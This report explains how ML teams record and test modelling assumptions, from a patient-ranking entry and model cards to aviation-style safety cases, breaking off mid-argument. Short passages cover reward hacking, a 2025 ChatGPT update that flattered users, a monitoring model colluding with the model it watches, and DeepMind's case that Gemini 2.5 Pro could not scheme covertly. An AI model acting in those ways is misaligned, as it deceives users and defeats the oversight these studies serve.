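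| Grounds | In March 2026, 1,300 Black patients averaged 4.1 conditions and 4,000 white patients averaged 3.9, a gap of 5% (95% interval: 1% to 9%) |
| Depends on | A-13: medical records list chronic conditions as completely for Black patients as for white patients |
| Test | Each quarter, recalculate the gap. The assumption holds if the whole 95% interval is within 10% in either direction, and is false if the whole interval is beyond 10%. Any other result is undecided |
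| Reason for the threshold | The programme's doctors judged that a smaller gap, under about 0.4 of a condition, would not change whom they chose |
| If it is false | Within 10 working days, stop automatic enrolment and have doctors choose patients from their records. Then retrain the model on a label that includes health |
| If it is undecided | Doctors review each automatic enrolment until a larger sample settles the question |
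| Owner | The head of clinical analytics runs the test. The chief medical officer decides on the response |
| Date | Written 12 March 2026. Next test due 12 June 2026 |
| Model version | Ranking model 3.2. The entry lapses when a new version replaces it |

The gap is the difference between the two averages as a share of the lower one:

gap = |m₁ − m₂| / min(m₁, m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average numbers of conditions in the two groups. The averages that Obermeyer and colleagues found at the 97th percentile, 4.8 and 3.8, give a gap of 26%, so this test would have caught the problem.

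The entry uses an interval because small samples give unreliable averages. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true gaps consistent with the data. If the number of conditions varies between patients with a standard deviation of 2.5, the sample in the entry gives an interval of about 4 percentage points either side of the measured gap. For a smaller plan with only 200 Black and 800 white patients near the cut-off, the interval would be about 10 points either side, so a measured gap of 5% could mean a true gap of 15%, or a gap of 5% in the other direction. A rule that only compared the measured 5% with 10% would pass the model even though the true gap could be above 10%.

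The entry includes A-13 because the test relies on medical records, and doctors can only record conditions they have diagnosed. Black patients who have trouble getting appointments may have illnesses that appear in no record. In that case the gap would look smaller than it is, and A-12 could pass the test even though it is false. Examining a random sample of patients from both groups could check A-13, but it would cost much more than a database query.

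### How practitioners record assumptions

Few teams seem to keep entries like this, judging by Mothilal and colleagues' interviews. They posted an open call in AI communities on Slack and LinkedIn, and 52 people replied. They chose 22 who had substantial experience of machine learning projects or of documents on responsible AI. Ten worked at technology companies, and the others at charities, consultancies, universities and a government body.

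The interviews were online and lasted about an hour. In the first part, the researchers asked interviewees how they recognise and handle assumptions in their own work. People can't report assumptions they don't know they are making, so in the second part the interviewees read passages from the documentation of three language models (PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2) and analysed them aloud. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then compared their codes and settled differences.

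Most interviewees said their usual way of working gave them little chance to look for assumptions deliberately. Instead, they reacted to surprises. A technical lead described taking some features for granted until a model did better than expected. The team would then check whether one of the most important features was leaking the answer. A lead data scientist said that questions about assumptions often came up only when a result had unexpected consequences for the business. A team that works this way won't examine a false assumption if the results look normal, as they did with the cost-predicting software.

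When people wrote assumptions down, they usually listed them as plain statements, without the conclusion each one supported. Dedicated "assumptions trackers" also rarely recorded why the team had made an assumption, why it was needed or what it implied for later work. Interviewees said that people forget assumptions if nobody spells them out at the time.

Some interviewees would probably object to the threshold in A-12. They warned that a number can hide a disagreement without settling it, and described teams arguing over whether to tolerate security violations in 0.5% or 1.0% of cases. Technical staff often stopped asking questions once they saw a figure such as "40% higher". Recording the reason beside the threshold partly answers this objection, because later readers can dispute the reason. The 10% is still a judgement, and another group of doctors might have chosen 5%.

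### Writing down the conclusion as well

Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each premise with its target, the conclusion or aim it supports. They demonstrate this on the report for PaLM 2, a Google language model. The developers answered "No" to a standard form's question about whether they had prioritised the perspectives of any particular groups when recruiting annotators, the people who label or rate examples.

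The researchers took the target to be inclusive hiring and found three unstated premises behind the answer:

- **Understanding of the target:** the world has equal representation by default, so no group needs priority.
- **Appropriateness of the action:** doing nothing is better than the alternatives, such as raising or lowering a group's representation.
- **Whether the action achieves the target:** hiring is inclusive when nobody gives any group priority.

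The same questions are useful for the patient-ranking model. If the target is to give places to the patients in greatest need, the team is assuming that the number of chronic conditions is a fair measure of need, that ranking by predicted cost is better than other options, such as asking doctors, and that ranking by cost picks out the sickest patients. A-12 tests only the last assumption. A team that started from its data would probably miss the first two.

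The proposal makes an assumption easier to argue about, but it doesn't specify a test, a response, an owner or a date. For example, nobody can show that "Hiring is inclusive when nobody gives any group priority" is false until someone specifies the population it applies to and how much deviation to tolerate.

The interviews are good evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers selected the 22 interviewees from volunteers, and 18 of them worked in the Global North. The study didn't compare the interviewees' accounts of their own practice with the records they kept. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that asking people about assumptions for an hour may make them sound more careful than they are. The researchers worked through the PaLM 2 example themselves and didn't test whether teams that write down targets find more false assumptions.

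### Assumptions beside design decisions: TCAS II

Aviation has an older and more thorough way of linking assumptions to what they support. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes intent specifications, which record a design and the reasons for it in the same document. They have seven levels, from the management plan through the system's purpose, design principles and components to its operation. Links between the levels let an engineer trace a component back to the requirement it serves, or an assumption forward to everything that relies on it. Engineers can write an intent specification in an ordinary text editor with hyperlinks.

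Leveson's main example is TCAS II, a device that helps airliners avoid mid-air collisions. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out which are a threat, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The table lists some of the assumptions in its specification.

| Design decision | Assumption behind it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Protect aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically | Commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute | Faster aircraft |
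| Work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile | Traffic may reach this density by 1990, and will not exceed it in the next 20 years | Busier airspace, or new ways of managing it |
| Let pilots switch off the instructions to climb or descend | Pilots will do this only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways | Pilots who switch them off at other times |
| Detect other aircraft by their transponders | All aircraft have working transponders | New kinds of aircraft that lack them |

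The figure of 1,200 knots is the closing speed of two airliners flying straight at each other at 600 knots each. An engineer who knows this can recalculate the figure when faster aircraft arrive. Without the explanation, Leveson writes, numbers "tend to become 'gospel'" and people are afraid to change them. The traffic assumption has an end date, after which someone has to review it. The assumption about switching off the instructions links to the procedure for auditing how pilots actually use the feature.

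The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen shows why an assumption also needs an owner, someone whose job is to check it. The designers of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, assumed that pilots would follow its instructions even when an air traffic controller contradicted them. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, lists assumptions that were false that night. Two controllers should have been on duty, but the centre had been leaving one alone at night for some time. The airline should have been training its pilots to follow TCAS, but it had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. Leveson identified these assumptions after the crash, when it was much easier to see which ones mattered, but an owner could have found beforehand that they were false.

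Model builders can copy the layout by putting the identifier A-12 in the training code, beside the line that makes total cost the label. This reference, which the Ariane 5 code had no equivalent of, lets an engineer who later wants to reuse the code see that the choice of label depends on a recorded assumption.

The method works less well for a trained model than for TCAS. Engineers chose every threshold in TCAS for a reason they could write down, but nobody chose the individual weights in a neural network. Developers can therefore record assumptions about a trained model only alongside the choices people made, such as the label, the rule for excluding patients or the enrolment cut-off.

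There is little evidence about how much effort it takes to document assumptions. Leveson documented the TCAS assumptions while taking part in its certification and reports that this did not require unreasonable effort, but adds that one person's experience is not scientific proof.

### How many entries to keep

A team could never record every assumption. Yang and colleagues found 3,084 assumptions in the code comments of nine deep learning frameworks, including 1,460 in TensorFlow, and that count covers only the assumptions programmers had mentioned. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, recommends recording critical assumptions, "not exhaustive capture of every background belief".

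Listing too few assumptions is also a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks because it wrote in its framework that safety cases need many assumptions but did not list them. The evaluation suggests that a developer relying on automated monitoring might list, for example, the assumptions that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that the monitoring model won't collude with the model it monitors.

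The British template ranks assumptions by the quality of the evidence for them and by how sensitive the results are to them. This is quick and directs attention to weak evidence, but a team may rate its evidence too highly. The Ariane engineers, for example, might well have rated their assumption about horizontal bias as sound.

Leveson prefers to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail at any time in the system's life, and how bad the result would be. She leaves out the probability of failure because engineers often estimate it badly. Boeing put the chance of a battery failure on its 787 at one in 10 million flight hours, and there were two in the first 52,000. The drawback is that almost any assumption could plausibly fail, so engineers have to rank assumptions mostly by how bad the result would be.

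Assumptions whose failure would be both serious and hard to notice should rank first. To identify them, the team supposes that each assumption is false and uses its "supports" field to find the decisions that would then be wrong. If A-12 is false, very sick patients lose their places and the software reports no error, so A-12 needs a full entry and a person to run its test. If the team assumes that one hospital's cost figures are in dollars when they are in cents, the predictions will be absurd and somebody will probably notice within a day, so an automatic check in the code is enough.

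Even a long list can be manageable if most entries need little attention. An early version of Leveson's approach, applied to a new safety authority at NASA, produced 250 potential risks. Most could be handled by changing the design or preparing a response in advance, and did not need continual checking. The space shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost Columbia, and Leveson reports that none helped predict the accident.

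## Datasheets, model cards and legally required documents: which assumptions they capture

Few teams keep entries like A-12, but many fill in a standard document when they release a dataset or model, and European law will soon require some of them to record assumptions. The standard documents are mostly meant to help outsiders decide whether a dataset or model suits their purpose. Assumptions appear in them as answers to questions about other things, and some kinds hardly appear at all.

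The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a good test case for the standard documents. It predicted patients' medical costs, and its builders wrongly assumed that cost measured need. If they had filled in each document honestly and in full, would a careful reader have found that assumption?

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for the creators of a dataset, from why they made it to who will maintain it. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The questions are meant to give buyers and users better information, and to get creators to reflect on "any underlying assumptions" while they can still change the plan, so the paper recommends reading all of them before collecting any data.

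The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, then revised them. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. They also reworded questions that tended to get just a yes or no.

Datasheet questions are strongest on how the data was generated. One asks whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, what that set is, whether the sample represents it and how anyone checked. Answering it gives much more useful detail than stating "The data is representative", although the question doesn't require a tolerance. Another asks whether any information is missing from individual records, and why. For the pneumonia data, an honest answer would have explained the heart rates of zero.

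Datasheets give labels less attention. The creators have to describe the label and explain how they obtained it. For the cost software, they could have written "total medical spending in the following year, from insurance claims", which is accurate but gives a reader no reason to question the label. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity (whether a measure captures the thing it stands for), though it may contain enough to show that validity is lacking. A later question, about anything in the data that could lead to unfair treatment of a group, could reveal the problem, but only if the person answering already knows that health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs.

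The datasheet questions don't cover relationships between features. One question covers links between records, such as friendships in a social network, but none would prompt a team to explain why asthma is associated with survival. The questions also omit the training objective, which is reasonable because people may use one dataset to train many models.

### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page description of a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a format that gives the model's intended uses, the uses it is unsuitable for, and its test results. The central idea is to report those results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups.

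Mitchell and colleagues use a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why a model card should report results for combinations of groups. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. A model's average scores can hide the same kind of gap. Reporting separate results therefore tests an assumption that builders often make without noticing, that a model that works well overall works well for everyone. The card can also report results under different conditions, such as different cameras or lighting.

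For the cost software, the card would have made things worse. The obvious measure of performance was how well the software predicted cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so the card would have shown almost equally good results for both groups. Reporting results separately for each group can't reveal that cost was a bad label when those results are themselves measured against cost.

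Mitchell and colleagues write that a model's card discloses "what assumptions were made during its development", but their summary of suggested prompts has no item for assumptions. A developer could put them under "Caveats and Recommendations" or leave them out. The section on training data can be very short because companies may be unwilling to reveal more, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest attaching a datasheet to supply the missing detail.

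### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, complain that model cards leave out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it and "what evidence would challenge those assumptions". That last item is close to the test field in A-12. Reward Reports are meant for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and for any other system that its builders keep retraining. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), datasheets cover the data, model cards cover the model, and Reward Reports complement them by covering what the system optimises.

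The designers state the system's goal in ordinary words and list the metrics that make up the reward. They list any metrics that they monitor but left out of the reward, and explain why they left them out. They describe known cases of reward hacking (a system earning reward without doing what its designers wanted) in the same field, and explain how their system avoids it. They explain how they measure each part of the reward and under what conditions those measurements are valid.

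The builders of the cost software would have had to write a goal such as "find the patients who most need extra care" in the same document as "predict total cost", and then say when cost is a valid measure of need. Neither a datasheet nor a model card puts the goal and the prediction target so close together. The builders could still have answered, truthfully, that cost is the standard measure in the industry.

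Gilbert and colleagues pay particular attention to how a system changes its surroundings. Navigation software, for example, sent so many drivers on a short cut through Los Gatos, a Californian town, that its suburban roads became congested. The software's predictions relied on the assumption that drivers following its advice wouldn't change the traffic. In a Reward Report, designers say which such effects they have taken into account and which they have left out.

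The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from its users. With help from the chatbot's designers, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report that raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline, and who could veto its public use. The questions are useful, but the example doesn't test whether teams that write Reward Reports notice more than teams that don't.

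Reward Reports also have a gap on relationships between features. They include no question about what else, apart from the intended goal, would have earned the same reward in training. The builders of the parcel robot could have answered every question correctly without mentioning that its dock was always at the north end of the warehouse.

| Kind of assumption | Datasheet | Model card | Reward Report |
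|---|---|---|---|
| Data-generating process | Many detailed questions | Very little, unless the team attaches a datasheet | Some questions about how data arrive and change |
| Labels and proxies | What the label is, but not whether it measures what matters | Left out | When the measurements behind the reward are valid |
| Relationships between features | Left out | Left out, though separate results for groups may expose a bad one | Left out |
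| Training objective | Left out | Reasons for the performance metrics, but not for the objective | The main subject |
| Conditions of use | Tasks to avoid | Intended and unsuitable uses, and results under different conditions | How the system changes its surroundings |

### Behaviour specifications

Some developers of large language models also publish a description of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Despite the name, a behaviour specification consists mostly of what Zave and Jackson call requirements, which are statements of what people want to be true.

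A published specification helps with the first step of diagnosis, deciding whether anything went wrong. Without one, users can only guess whether the company intended an odd refusal or a strange compliment. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT flattered its users and sometimes praised plainly bad ideas. Under OpenAI's Model Spec at the time, models were not supposed to be sycophantic, so outsiders could tell that this was a fault and not a new policy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

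A behaviour specification doesn't help much in tracing a failure to a modelling assumption. It lets a reader see that the model departed from what the company wanted, but not what the company believed about its training data, its human raters or its reward. Anthropic's constitution gives reasons for wanting much of the behaviour it specifies for Claude, and readers can dispute them, but those reasons don't explain why anyone expected the training to produce that behaviour.

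### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these sources that will make some builders write down what their data are supposed to measure. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or education. Its Article 10 requires a provider's data practices to cover "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". If this had applied to the cost software, its builders would have had to state their assumption that spending represents medical need.

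This point would not have required the builders to test the statement or say what would show it to be false. "Spending represents medical need" might be enough to satisfy it. Other parts of the article go further, requiring providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, identify gaps in the data, and use data that suit the place and the people the system is for. A conscientious search for bias might have led the builders to compare the health of patients with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

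Providers must also write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request, but they need not publish it. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the required contents, which include the main design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs. The list therefore covers the training objective and, like Leveson's intent specifications, keeps each choice with the reason for it. Like the voluntary documents, it has no item specifically about features that happened to be correlated in the training data.

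None of these duties applies yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them shortly before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. The new dates, according to the law firm summary in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

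- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already come under EU safety law

The Omnibus did not change Article 10's wording on assumptions. It did simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes.

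### American guidance for banks

American banks had similar guidance much earlier. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. It is usually cited by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, limitations and key assumptions.

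The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the rescinded documents. The Federal Reserve numbers the replacement SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, but it states that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for scoring credit but not a language model that reads loan applications. The agencies plan to ask for information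 about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

### Do engineers with a datasheet notice more?

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that Boyd reported in a 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, and published as a paper in 2021. Twenty-three machine learning engineers each received a description of the same imaginary job and 171 photographs to consider as training data. In the description, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately skewed the photographs, so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

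Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. All the engineers then worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, and Boyd recorded whether each raised an ethical problem before being asked about one.

| | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Raised any ethical problem unprompted | 7 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| Raised biased training data unprompted | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 |

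Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without being prompted, which surprised Boyd, and four of them raised their first problem while reading it. One had been dismissing most of it as irrelevant, but admitted to feeling uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them.

The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets made no difference, a gap in their favour at least as large as seven against four would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. There was hardly any difference on biased training data, which a datasheet should be especially good at revealing. All 12 engineers without a datasheet also named at least one problem by the end of the interview that followed. As Boyd acknowledges, the datasheet may have encouraged people to mention things they already knew. That could still be valuable at work, where there is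 no interviewer. According to the dissertation's abstract, engineers with datasheets also noticed problems earlier, but Boyd found the moment of noticing too hard to pin down to report the timings.

Two other details of the experiment call for caution. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about racial bias. Boyd also wrote the datasheet, which stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, so the experiment tested whether engineers notice a written warning but not whether people who write datasheets think to include one.

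Boyd was counting ethical problems, but the transcripts also contain some modelling assumptions. One engineer read in the datasheet that every photograph was centred on a face and realised within a few seconds that security footage would not be. The datasheet had revealed a false assumption about the conditions of use. Boyd reports that the engineers widely agreed that the photographs would differ from the shops' own footage.

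### How much people fill in

A document is useful as a warning only if its author has filled it in. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keyword searches to see which sections appeared in the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models. The 32,111 that had cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

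| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often fill in the section closest to a provenance record, which typically covers settings, training data and the steps needed to repeat the training. Assumptions are more likely to appear under limitations, but only 30.1% of the limitations sections discussed the data, so about 5% of all model cards discussed it there. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for the whole test set, although model cards were invented mainly to report separate results for different groups.

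Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This suggests that people prefer models with documentation, but it does not show whether they used them more safely. Each card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The employee had presumably not trained most of these models, so a card can look thorough even if its author doesn't know what the builders assumed.

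*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent survey of the largest developers, scored 13 companies on 100 items that a company could disclose about its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. Assumptions about the data-generating process and the conditions of use are therefore the hardest of the five kinds for an outsider to check.

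Part of the fall occurred because the team added new companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, applied stricter criteria to several items. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index counts only public information, so a low score doesn't prove that a company keeps poor records. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead companies to share information privately. The technical documentation required by the AI Act will be an example.

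Boyd measured whether people notice problems, and the surveys measured whether documents are complete or public. None of these studies tested whether investigators find the cause of a failure sooner when they have the system's documents. Completeness is a poor substitute for that test, because the builders of the cost software could have filled in every section of a model card without recording anything an investigator would suspect.

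### Cards that software writes, and cards that nobody updates

Software was already writing parts of model cards in 2022. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched the standard text of two tools that train a model and then fill in part of its card. Automating this is sensible because a program can track its own emissions more reliably than a person who has to remember to look them up. It is also sensible to automate the recording of settings, data versions and most of the rest of a provenance record.

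A language model can now draft the whole card from a team's code and notes, which is riskier when the card is meant to record assumptions. Gebru and colleagues argue that nobody should automate datasheets, because answering the questions is what makes creators think. A model can easily produce "The training data may not represent all populations", and a keyword-based survey would count the limitations section as complete even if nobody on the team had thought about that sentence or read it.

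Someone who investigates a failure later may also be unable to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a recorded assumption. Suppose the record includes the assumption that cost reflects medical need. If a team member wrote this before release, it is evidence of what the team believed, but if a language model inferred it from the code, it is a guess, perhaps a good one. A team can avoid this confusion by letting the model suggest assumptions and recording who confirmed each one, and when.

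Datasheets and model cards also go out of date. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version of a dataset, but admit that this won't work for data that change constantly. Gilbert and colleagues point out that many people use a model through an online interface, and the developer can replace the model without changing the interface. A customer who read the model card in March may be using a different model by June without knowing it.

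In a Reward Report, the designers set a date for the next review and list events that should bring it forward, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. They also keep a changelog of what they changed and why, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other documents. The changelog helps with diagnosis because an investigator needs to know what the team believed when it released the version that failed. Overwriting a model card with each release keeps it current but deletes the version the investigator needs.

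## Tying assumptions to safety claims, and having outsiders test them

A reader of a model card has to work out which of the developer's conclusions depend on which assumptions. In a safety case, the developer writes that reasoning down, from the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use down to the test results and other evidence. An engineer who learns that an assumption is false can then find the claims that relied on it, and an outsider can look for steps that don't follow.

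Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for the most capable AI systems, partly because writing out the whole argument is a good way to find its weak points.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed, the top box contains a claim such as "The control system is safe". Lines run down from it to narrower claims, and from those to evidence. Boxes at the side hold context, assumptions and justifications. (GSN users call claims "goals" and evidence "solutions".)

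Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give the example of a control system whose engineers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. The engineers rule out one hazard by mathematical proof. For two others, they use fault trees, which combine the failure rates of components, to show that each is rare enough. The list of hazards appears beside the argument as context. If that list is incomplete, the system can still be unsafe even after the engineers have dealt with everything on it.

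In Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), another common notation, the step from evidence to a claim has its own box, and the team must also state why the step is valid. CAE users call this statement a side-warrant. Suppose a detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians in a set of test images, and the team claims that it will find 99.9% of those on the road. The step is valid only if the test images resemble what the camera will see on the road, so the side-warrant is a modelling assumption.

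A safety case can also include defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Someone might object that all the test images date from one summer. The team then has to answer the objection, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, engineers keep looking for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

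An entry from an assumption record, such as A-12, can be added to either kind of diagram because its "supports" field already lists the claims it supports.

### A small argument for a trained detector

The University of York also publishes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a trained component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. It has six stages, each with a GSN template. The argument below follows those stages for an imaginary shuttle bus, and its numbers are illustrative.

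A university runs the driverless shuttle in daylight on campus roads, at up to 30 km/h. A trained detector looks for pedestrians in camera images, and the shuttle brakes when the detector finds one in its path. The engineers first have to decide how small a figure the detector must be able to find. The shuttle needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is its deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres at 30 km/h. A person of height H at that distance appears

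h = fH/d

pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 1,000, a child one metre tall is 100 pixels tall at 10 metres. The engineers leave a margin and write down this assumption:

> At the last moment when braking would still prevent a collision, any pedestrian in the shuttle's path is at least 80 pixels tall in the image.

They attach it to the top claim, along with the speed limit and the other conditions of use.

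| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The detector finds pedestrians early enough for the shuttle to stop | The five claims below |
| Requirements | It is enough to find 99.9% of pedestrians who are at least 80 pixels tall | The stopping-distance calculation |
| Data | The images are relevant to the campus, complete, accurately labelled and balanced | An audit of the images |
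| Learning | The type of model and its settings suit the requirement | The training log and a comparison of models |
| Verification | The model finds 99.9% of such pedestrians in images its developers never saw | Results from a separate test team |
| Deployment | The model gives the same answers on the shuttle's computer as in the laboratory, and fast enough | Timing tests on the shuttle |

The four adjectives in the data row come from AMLAS. "Complete" has a definite meaning here because the requirement gives a size. The auditors can check whether the images include enough children who are 80 pixels tall, which they could not do if the requirement were only to "detect every pedestrian".

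### Following a failed assumption through the argument

In Kelly and McDermid's maintenance procedure, engineers recognise that something has challenged the safety case, find which box in the diagram it affects, trace the damage from there, decide on a repair, and carry it out.

The first step can be the hardest, because an assumption can become false without any change to the system. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. A safety case might assume that drivers act on it, but drivers who hear it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. Similarly, if the university raises the shuttle's speed limit to 50 km/h to keep to a timetable, people may not think of the detector's safety case, because the detector itself hasn't changed.

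If someone checks the assumption, the calculation takes a minute. At 50 km/h the shuttle needs 23 metres to stop, and at that distance the child is only 43 pixels tall in the image. The assumption is false, so the engineers draw a cross over it.

Tracing the damage follows two rules. When a claim or a piece of evidence fails, engineers check the claims that it supports, and also whatever supports it and the context around it. When an assumption fails, they check the claim it is attached to and everything underneath, because the lower claims inherit it. These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They mark everything the change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it really does affect:

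- The requirement is now wrong, since a detector could meet it and still find a child too late.
- The data claim loses its support. The auditors looked for figures of 80 pixels or more, and nobody knows whether the images include enough smaller ones.
- The learning claim needs another look. If the team had the model shrink each image to save time, a child 43 pixels tall could almost vanish.
- The verification result is still true of larger figures, but it no longer helps to show that the shuttle will stop.
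- The deployment claim survives, because a faster shuttle does not slow down its computer.
- The top claim has lost its support.

Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record why they judged a claim unaffected, as with the shuttle's computer. If that judgement is wrong, the engineers will miss the rest of the damage. It also matters where the team attached the assumption. If it had attached the 80-pixel assumption only to the requirement, an engineer could have traced the damage up to the top claim without looking at the data.

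Engineers can repair an argument by weakening its claim, restricting the conditions of use, or finding new evidence. The university could go back to 30 km/h wherever people cross the road. It could also collect images of smaller figures, retrain the model and test it again. Or it could change the system. A lens with twice the focal length would make the child 87 pixels tall at 23 metres, so the original assumption would be true again. But the lens would also narrow the camera's view, so the detector might miss someone stepping in from the side, and all the training images would have come from the old lens. Engineers therefore have to trace the effects of each repair in the same way as the original damage. They then rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

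Some arguments hold up better than others when they lose an assumption or a piece of evidence. One of Kelly and McDermid's examples is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If engineers discovered a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests would still support the claim that the computer responds in time. If the corrected tool gave 2.9 seconds, they would update that figure but not the claims that depend on it, because 2.9 seconds is still within the limit. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommend building in safety margins and independent kinds of evidence.

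The shuttle's argument has a small margin and almost no independence, since the requirement, the audit and the tests were all based on the same assumption of 80 pixels. Many arguments about trained models probably share this weakness, because training and test data tend to come from the same collection. A radar that detects people without using the camera would give the shuttle's argument some independence.

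Even engineers who follow the procedure carefully can't trace an unrecorded assumption without what Kelly and McDermid call "a significant amount of detective work". The diagram also leaves out some connections, such as when one analysis uses another's results, and engineers have to resolve those first. Kelly and McDermid found that software to follow the links was vital for all but trivial examples. They demonstrated the procedure on worked examples but did not measure whether engineers who use it miss fewer consequences.

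### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so DeepMind argued instead that Gemini lacked the ability to do severe harm even if it had them.

The argument uses two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. If H means that the model causes severe harm, T that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, the argument is

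H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

therefore not H

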